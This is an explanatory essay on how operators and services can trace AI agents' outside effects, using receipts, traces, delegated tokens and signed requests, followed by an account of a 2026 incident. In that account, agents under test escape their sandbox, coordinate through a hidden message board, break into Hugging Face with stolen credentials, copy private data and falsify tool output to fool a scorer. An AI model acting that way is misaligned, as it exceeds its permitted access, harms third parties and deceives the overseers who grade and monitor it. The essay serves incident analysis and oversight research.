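The supplier signs the receipt with a key that neither the agent nor the company running it has, so neither can forge one. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that checks an agent's actions, also describes receipts. These name the person, the agent and the service account, but the checking software issues them, so they don't provide evidence from the receiving service.

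The hashes let the shop check its own records. If the harness logged B-1042 but the supplier received B-1057, the hash of the logged request won't match the one in the receipt.

A receipt may add very little evidence about the effects of the cancellation. The supplier replied "202 Accepted", so a receipt issued at that point proves only that the supplier accepted the request. The supplier could describe the refund or the emails in an optional Sello field, but it would probably have to issue a second receipt once the queued work had finished.

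A complete receipt is 467 bytes. On Figuera's laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. These tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so they leave out the time to submit a receipt over the network. A service could submit the receipt in the background after replying to the agent.

Receipts can be missing without the shop knowing. An operator of the public log could return only ten of the shop's twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. An agent that uses a service outside the scheme produces no receipt there. The supplier could also sign a false receipt. If the shop loses its private key, it can never read its old receipts.

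### A shared trace

An audit log shows the order of events but not always which events caused others. If the supplier cancels forty orders in nine seconds and then sends 1,000 emails, the timestamps alone don't show which cancellation triggered the emails, but a trace that continues through the supplier's queue can.

A trace also isn't limited to one customer's account. The spans for all 1,000 emails would appear beneath the span for the cancellation. An unfiltered copy would therefore show the shop the effect missing from its audit log, but the supplier is unlikely to share one.

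The order's status could arrive in seconds and the refund in days, unless a dropped header or the supplier's sampling has left them out.

### Reports from the people affected

Sometimes only the people affected by an agent's action notice its effects. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent's deployer (the company that runs it for users) may not be able to observe its downstream effects. For example, if agent A sends agent B a harmful instruction, A's deployer can't observe what B then does. The paper proposes reporting systems through which people and other agents could describe such incidents. These would be especially useful for agents that run on a user's own computer, where no company is monitoring them.

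A report may arrive within minutes or never. A shop that gets the restock email has no reason to connect it with an agent, and may be glad to hear about the cables. If someone complains, they will write to the supplier, which must then trace the email back to B-1042 and decide whether to tell the bicycle shop. A reporting system must also handle false reports, which agents can write convincingly and in large numbers.

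Someone who encounters a troublesome agent may not know who owns it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting canaries, distinctive pieces of text, where the agent will read them. Suppose an unknown agent keeps filling in a shop's contact form. The shop could put an unusual phrase in its reply and give that phrase to the agent's vendor, which would search its records to find the customer responsible. Simple phrases worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody was trying to hide the agent. If someone is trying to hide it, the shop can use a canary whose meaning survives paraphrasing. In both cases, the vendor has to keep searchable records and agree to search them, and the method can't trace an agent that someone runs without a vendor.

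### Whose name is in the service's log?

The supplier's log lists the request to cancel B-1057 under owner@bikeshop.example. The agent was using the owner's token that afternoon, but the owner may also have been logged in to the supplier's website, and the entry would be the same whichever of them made the request.

The shop can change this by giving the agent different credentials:

| What the agent uses | What the supplier's log could contain |
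|---|---|
| The owner's token | owner@bikeshop.example |
| A second token for the owner's account | owner@bikeshop.example, token 2 |
| An account of its own | purchasing-agent@bikeshop.example |
| A delegated token | purchasing-agent, acting for owner@bikeshop.example |

A **second token** is the easiest to set up, but it helps only if the service logs which token made each request. GitHub's self-hosted Enterprise Server logs this, and administrators can search for every event performed with a specific token.

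If an agent has a separate account, the system's log records its actions under its own name. GitHub's Copilot agent seems to work this way. According to agenticlately's *GH-600 Study Prep*, unofficial exam notes that cite GitHub's documentation, a search for `actor:Copilot` returns that agent's actions. But if ten employees share one agent account, the log doesn't show which of them gave the instruction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own ID, linked to its principal, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical agents apart.

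A **delegated token** names both a person and the agent acting for them. In an extension to OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use a person's account on another service, the token's `sub` field identifies the person and its `act` field identifies the agent. If the agent passes the job to a second agent, the token can record that too. The supplier has to support such tokens and store both names, because a log with space for only one actor can't show both the person and the agent.

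None of this helps on a website where the agent has no account. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a protocol for that case, usually known as Web Bot Auth. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own domain. It signs each of the agent's web requests with the matching private key and adds a header, `Signature-Agent`, that helps the website find the public key. The website can then check that the request came from that company and not from someone else using its name.

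The signature identifies the company but not the customer who gave the instruction. To identify the bicycle shop, the website would have to ask the company to look up the request in its records.

Web Bot Auth is still a draft, which an IETF working group had adopted by September 2026, but large companies have already begun using it. CHEQ, which sells bot-detection software, reports that OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, that Shopify announced support in May and that Google began signing requests from its own bots in June. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes work on the protocol with OpenAI and Amazon's AgentCore, and mentions Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay as schemes with the same goal. These announcements don't show what share of agent traffic is signed.

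### Proposals for shared infrastructure

Each of these remedies covers only one service. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that an OAuth token can't link an agent's activity across services, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. If the shop's agent uses a supplier, a payment company and a courier, an investigator has to match entries in three logs by timestamp and guesswork.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) suggests that agents include an identifier with selected outputs, for example as a header on each API request. The identifier could indicate only that an agent is involved, or it could identify a particular agent and link to an "agent card" listing its goals, tools, developer and user. A service could monitor requests as they arrive and refuse those without an identifier.

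They also want both the deployer and the service to keep logs. They argue that a deployer's log is better for understanding the agent's behaviour as a whole, while a service's log may show more about the effects of using that service. This fits the bicycle shop's experience, where only the supplier's log contained the refund.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) develops the idea of identifiers for individual running copies of an AI system, such as one chat session, and compares them to the ID of a particular Boeing 747. According to the paper, these identifiers are most warranted where the system could have a large impact, such as in financial transactions.

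The 2025 paper by Chan, Wei and colleagues adds a way to connect an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. The name needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it for good reason, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. The paper also proposes rollbacks, which are standard ways to undo an agent's actions. A rollback might have let the supplier restore the tyre order in October if the shop had noticed in time.

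Much of this is still a proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as "less mature".

### Objections and replies

**Privacy.** If an agent does most of a shop's buying, a record of the agent's actions is largely a record of the shop's purchases. Anyone who could search for one identifier across many services would learn what the shop buys, from whom and when. Chan, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose limits on access. Most parties would get only totals or records without names, and investigators would get identifiable records only if they showed a compelling need. The shop could also use a different identifier at each service and have an intermediary keep the list. That would keep the services from combining their records, but the intermediary would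 then hold very sensitive data.

**Burden on services.** Receipts take little computing power. By Figuera's figures, a service that handles a million calls a day would need about seven and a half minutes of processor time and 467 MB of storage for each day's receipts. Staff time and legal risk are probably larger burdens. Staff have to define the events, carry identifiers through old software and answer customers' questions, and a customer can use a signed receipt as evidence against the service.

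Power could become concentrated in certified companies if services accept only their agents. The bicycle shop might then have to stop using an agent it runs itself, and the certified companies might log far more than necessary or offer nothing in the owner's language. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards, requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, and funding open-source tools and a free certifier. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free TLS certificates. Web Bot Auth avoids part of the problem, since anyone with a domain can publish a key, but each website still decides whose signatures to accept.

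A poor standard could also be hard to replace. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of BGP, the protocol that internet networks use to share which addresses they can reach. BGP doesn't verify this information, which is how a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide in 2008. Networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version.

Figuera says that Sello had no adoption in 2026 and that services have no reason to issue receipts. He suggests this could change if the law required receipts, if payment systems settled only transactions that have them, or if customers were willing to pay more for them.

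The legal route looks weaker than he suggests. He cites Articles 12 and 26 of the EU AI Act, but a supplier that only receives an agent's requests is neither a provider nor a deployer, so a requirement for suppliers would need a new rule. Payment companies seem more promising, because they already handle disputes between buyers and sellers and would benefit from better evidence.

The progress of Web Bot Auth fits this account. It helps websites decide which bots to trust, and CHEQ reports that authenticated requests to Shopify qualify for higher rate limits. Both sides therefore benefit, whereas a receipt mainly benefits the principal. Services are likely to learn more about the agents that contact them before principals learn much more about the services.

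### Effects that nobody's records contain

Suppose the supplier, the payment company, the mail provider and all 1,000 shops on the waiting list gave the owner their complete records. The owner could then confirm the refund, count the emails and see which shops ordered cables afterwards, but could not always tell whether they ordered because of the email.

Some effects would still be missing because nobody wrote them down. A warehouse worker might have noticed the cancellation and told a colleague to stop stocking that brand. The spread of information is even harder to trace. If the agent had sent the shop's customer list to the wrong address, the recipient could show that they had deleted the email, but no record could prove that nobody had copied the names first.

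Other effects are too spread out to appear in any one account. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn of impacts that are delayed and visible only in aggregate. If agents at hundreds of shops each cancelled a few orders in October, the supplier might raise its prices in spring to cover the extra work. An economist might be able to estimate the agents' combined contribution to the increase, but not B-1042's share.

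## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the reach of these records?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had records of what its agents did, and Hugging Face had records of what happened on its servers. But the two companies didn't realise that they were looking at the same attack until nine days after the break-in began.

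OpenAI had more information than most operators would have. Its transcripts of the runs included the agents' reasoning, which Claude Code, for example, always removes from its exports. Missing telemetry therefore explains only part of the delay.

### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it turned off the filters that normally block risky requests to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but could get software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally.

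The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages in the package service, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, and found working credentials, already public, that belonged to Hugging Face users. They then got into Hugging Face's production systems, ran commands on 41 of its data-processing workers and copied four private code repositories.

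OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records for six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

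### The two timelines

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights in the package service | |
| 27 June | First alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the run continue | |
| 5 July | Second alert, after the package service fails. Staff take it offline | |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11 July | | Agents enter production systems |
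| 13 July | | The company cuts off their access |
| 16 July | | The company announces the breach |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | Third alert. Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials and report them | The company recognises two of the credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | |

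All of OpenAI's alerts were about its own systems. On 27 June, a security tool detected network scanning inside the research environment. Responders found that agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert on 5 July came after the agents' traffic had overwhelmed the package service. This time responders found that an intruder had taken control of it. They closed the holes they knew of and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory.

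The alert on 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. It concerned unusual use of internal accounts during a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to OpenAI, that activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but investigating it led the company to discover its role there. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role much later, or from someone else.

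Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. Its security software uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise, and a correlation among those signals exposed the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents got in early on a Saturday and lost access that Monday. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

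### Who held which records

| Record | Who held it in mid-July | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | OpenAI | Commands, their output and the agents' reasoning |
| The package service's storage | OpenAI | The agents' messages to one another |
| Security alerts | OpenAI | Unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | Activity on its servers and its API |
| Logs on an outside sandbox | A customer of the cloud company Modal, until Hugging Face retrieved some of them | Commands that the agents ran from there |
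| Files in a storage account | A user of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | Tools, stolen credentials and replies from other systems |
| Files from two public repositories | Hugging Face, and a security firm that had copied them | Tools, command output and stolen files |

OpenAI's transcripts contained far more about the inside of Hugging Face than an ordinary customer's log would. When the bicycle shop cancels an order, it gets back a status code. OpenAI's agents ran commands inside Hugging Face's systems and brought back the output, which included server settings, lists of machines and rows from private datasets. In control theory terms, the break-in added outputs that no customer receives.

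Even so, the transcripts contained only what the agents had requested and received, so they couldn't show that Hugging Face had noticed the intruder or had replaced a stolen credential after an agent last used it.

### How the companies made the connection

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from the Organization 1 account where the agents had been storing material. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and it replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the story in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

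OpenAI took the match as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The match wasn't conclusive, because the agents had left stolen credentials in public places where another attacker could have found them. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package service and the same account at Organization 1. A second attacker would be unlikely to leave all these traces.

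It helped that both companies had kept some unusual strings of text and that someone asked about them. No trace ID, signed request or receipt was involved. Those methods work when an agent identifies itself, and these agents were using other people's credentials.

OpenAI and Hugging Face could have compared their records earlier. They were already in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a customer worried about its own data. If OpenAI had searched its recent agent transcripts for Hugging Face's domain name that day, it would probably have found the attack. It later used that domain name as one of the search terms when selecting transcripts for the outside researchers.

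Hugging Face didn't know whom to ask. In its 16 July announcement, it described the attacker as an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model, possibly an open-weight one (one that anyone can download and run). Hugging Face's evidence included an OpenAI hostname, but it isn't clear when Hugging Face found it or whether the name was obviously OpenAI's.

Part of the delay arose inside OpenAI, where no contract or privacy rule kept the records apart. In May, a team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, and the responders on 27 June had also seen a message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the board's existence wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Responders opened a security incident over the compromised package service on 5 July, but the cyber tests resumed two days later.

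### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

On 27 July, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline of the attack. On the companion replay page, Hugging Face counts 17,613 actions and groups them into about 6,280 clusters.

Much of this came from the sandbox that the Modal customer had rented. The agents had taken it over and used it as a base for the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation of its method:

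1. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox.
2. It deciphered most of the encrypted material in them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model.
3. It matched the recovered actions to shell commands and test submissions.
4. It compared them with its own platform logs.

A chart by an IT company, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, divides the actions by day:

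| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping from the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through Hugging Face's servers and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

The 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, 28% of the total, came before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Of these, the company's own servers could have logged only those that sent a request to its public website or API. If the agents had wiped the sandbox, or its logs had been unavailable, most of the actions from those two days would be missing from the reconstruction.

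The total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the company retrieved only some of the sandbox's logs. It also can't be compared directly with the 70,000 messages and files at OpenAI, because those were communications between agents, most of which never touched Hugging Face.

Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the evidence, because it first tried commercial language models and their safety filters blocked the attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. A service that plans to investigate agents with a hosted model should check beforehand that the model will accept such material.

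Hugging Face concluded that the agents had read only five customer datasets and some operational data about search queries. OpenAI's transcripts couldn't have established that, because ruling out other reads requires a record of everything else on the platform. The conclusion depends on Hugging Face's logs being complete and unaltered for a weekend when the agents had administrator-level access to at least one of its clusters.

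### How far the accounts agree

All the accounts describe the same main events, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. The outside researchers worked from data that OpenAI had supplied. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's account.

The companies' records differ on when agents first had administrator rights in an outside sandbox. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first command Hugging Face recovered that ran with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox dates from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. In OpenAI's table of events, agents first ran code in the Modal customer's sandbox at 08:30 and first had confirmed administrator rights there at 11:34. The companies may have used different standards for "confirmed", or OpenAI's records may lack the earlier commands.

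They also disagree about why the agents did it. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI describes a similar motive. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already believed their tasks were impossible. They had a way to produce correct answers but thought the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

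Either motive could lead to the same commands, since an agent would search the same private datasets in both cases. The service's logs can show which files the agents opened but not what they were looking for. The model's reasoning is better evidence of motive, though it is still the model's own account.

More evidence came from outside both companies. The agents had used public repositories on Hugging Face to store tools and stolen data, and a threat-intelligence firm's software automatically copied 510 files from two of them. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a post by that firm, covers uploads from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning, about 8% of the whole campaign. The firm found tools for much broader spying than the search for test answers seemed to need. It also found a change to a container image (a packaged copy of a program and its files) but couldn't determine its purpose.

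The files included working credentials, one of which was a database credential with no expiry date. Anyone who visited those repositories during the attack could have copied them. Hugging Face's logs might show how often people downloaded the files, but not what they did with them.

### What METR and Redwood's researchers could establish

Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence.

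The transcripts contained approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct in the time available. The researchers estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. The estimates are accurate enough to show when the attack grew or slowed. But with hundreds of agents active at once, they would often be too rough to match a single command to a line in Hugging Face's logs.

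Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because some sandboxes had been reset during a run. Some transcripts also ended early. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers looked for the action that had written each of 100 random messages from the board. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true figure could easily be five or six percentage points higher or lower.

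That method can't count anything missing from both records. OpenAI had also chosen most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address, so they probably wouldn't include an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

Agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents did this to deceive the scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would read their transcripts. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, and the preparations for them were still visible.

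The true number is probably higher, because the language model that searched the transcripts for tampering missed several cases that the researchers knew about. A more skilful forgery would also be harder to find. Wijk and colleagues found no half-successful attempts to hide large changes, and they argue that there would probably be some if any agents had hidden such changes completely. But they can't rule out that some agents did.

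OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. This seems inconsistent with the false output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave to outside investigators. OpenAI may mean that nobody altered a log after the software stored it, and the researchers found no such case either. But a transcript can accurately record what a tool returned even when that text was false. A hash chain wouldn't have revealed the false output, just as it wouldn't have revealed that aider falsified records.

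**The message board.** By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the systems that stored the board, so they could have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. The researchers saw agents try and fail to do this in the transcripts, but had no transcripts from 19 July. In its table of events, OpenAI reports that agents also obtained credentials for its security-monitoring tool that afternoon, but doesn't report that they used them.

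Most transcripts were too long for people to read, often millions of tokens, so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that took some time to find, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. In one case, an agent in the attack had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the agent that reviewed the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis, but say they might have missed some.

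OpenAI set the period under investigation, which excluded the attack on its own infrastructure, and it could remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

### OpenAI's claim about its newer monitoring

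OpenAI has since extended the automatic monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI says the current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. No outsider has published a test of this claim.

A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would plausibly have had plenty to find, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that even agents that wanted to falsify their transcripts showed no interest in changing their recorded reasoning. Such a monitor might do less well with a future model that kept its plans out of its reasoning.

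The claim is also easier to satisfy in hindsight, because OpenAI knows which behaviour to look for. OpenAI's report doesn't give the monitor's false-alarm rate. If the system paged staff about hundreds of harmless runs each week, they might give a real warning no more attention than they gave the one on 27 June.

By 27 June OpenAI had an alert and a largely correct explanation of it, but the run continued. A new rule about how staff respond might therefore have changed the outcome. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious warning is false.

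A warning "more than a day" before the breach could still have come after a good deal of unauthorised activity. The agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they got data out of Hugging Face's production systems, so a warning one day before the breach would have come after they had been online for about two days. By then they had taken over the Modal customer's sandbox and begun using the account at Organization 1.

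### Who noticed, and how late

The agents affected several outside parties, and the published accounts give a rough idea of when someone noticed each effect:

| Effect | Start | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in an unrelated training run write files to Hugging Face | 26 May | OpenAI, apparently in its later investigation | Probably 55 days or more |
| Agents use the Modal customer's sandbox | 9 July | Hugging Face, while stopping the intrusion | About 4 days |
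| Agents use the account at Organization 1 | 9 July | OpenAI, and Hugging Face at an unknown date | At most 11 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | Hugging Face | About 2 days |
| The same intrusion | 11 July | OpenAI, which ran the agents | 9 days |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion a week before the company whose agents were responsible did. OpenAI doesn't report that the Modal customer or the owner of the storage account noticed anything themselves. If they found out, it was because a larger company was investigating something else.

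The files from 26 May are the clearest case of a record that nobody read. OpenAI's web gateway logged the agents writing them to a Hugging Face repository under a user's account. OpenAI calls this the earliest confirmed case of its agents writing a file to an external platform, and says it has no evidence of a connection with the July attack. OpenAI therefore had a record of its agents writing to a third-party system about eight weeks before the two companies compared their findings. It doesn't mention telling Hugging Face at the time.

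These delays all come from one company's agents over a few months, so they are a poor basis for an average. The behaviour wasn't unique to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, and refer to a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests.

### Incidents that nobody notices

An effect becomes a case only after someone notices and reports it. The Hugging Face attack was easy to notice because it involved thousands of actions over a weekend against a company with a security team, and the agents' earlier traffic had already knocked out a service at OpenAI. If an agent sends the bicycle shop's supplier one mistaken request with a valid key, the request is unlikely to set off an alarm at either company.

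Published cases also make detection look faster than it is, because incidents that take longest to discover aren't known yet. Suppose 100 agents each caused some outside effect on 1 July 2026:

| When someone notices | Number of effects | Known by 7 October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Within a week | 20 | Yes |
| After one week to three months | 20 | Yes |
| After four months to a year | 20 | No |
| Never | 40 | No |

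An investigator who collected the known cases on 7 October would have 40, all with delays of 98 days or less. They might conclude that people usually discover such effects within three months, even though 60% of the cases in this example were still unknown.

Discovering one incident can reveal others. After July, OpenAI searched millions of past agent runs, and its table of events now begins on 20 April with a file that an agent wrote to the package service. The search covered only OpenAI's records, so it could find effects elsewhere only if the transcripts or gateway logs contained some sign of them.

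What the public learns also depends on what companies disclose. OpenAI and Hugging Face both chose to publish long accounts, but METR's researchers were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. A company that finds a small, embarrassing effect in its agents' logs may fix the problem and tell only the affected service, or no one.

An operator could run a test to estimate how many of its agents' effects go unnoticed. With a service's agreement, it could have agents make a known number of harmless but unauthorised changes to that service, without telling the monitoring staff on either side. It would then count how many changes each team reported and how long they took to report them. If the teams together found 12 of 40 changes within a month, the operator would know that most changes of that kind go unnoticed for at least that long. The test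 would reveal little about effects that nobody had thought to include.
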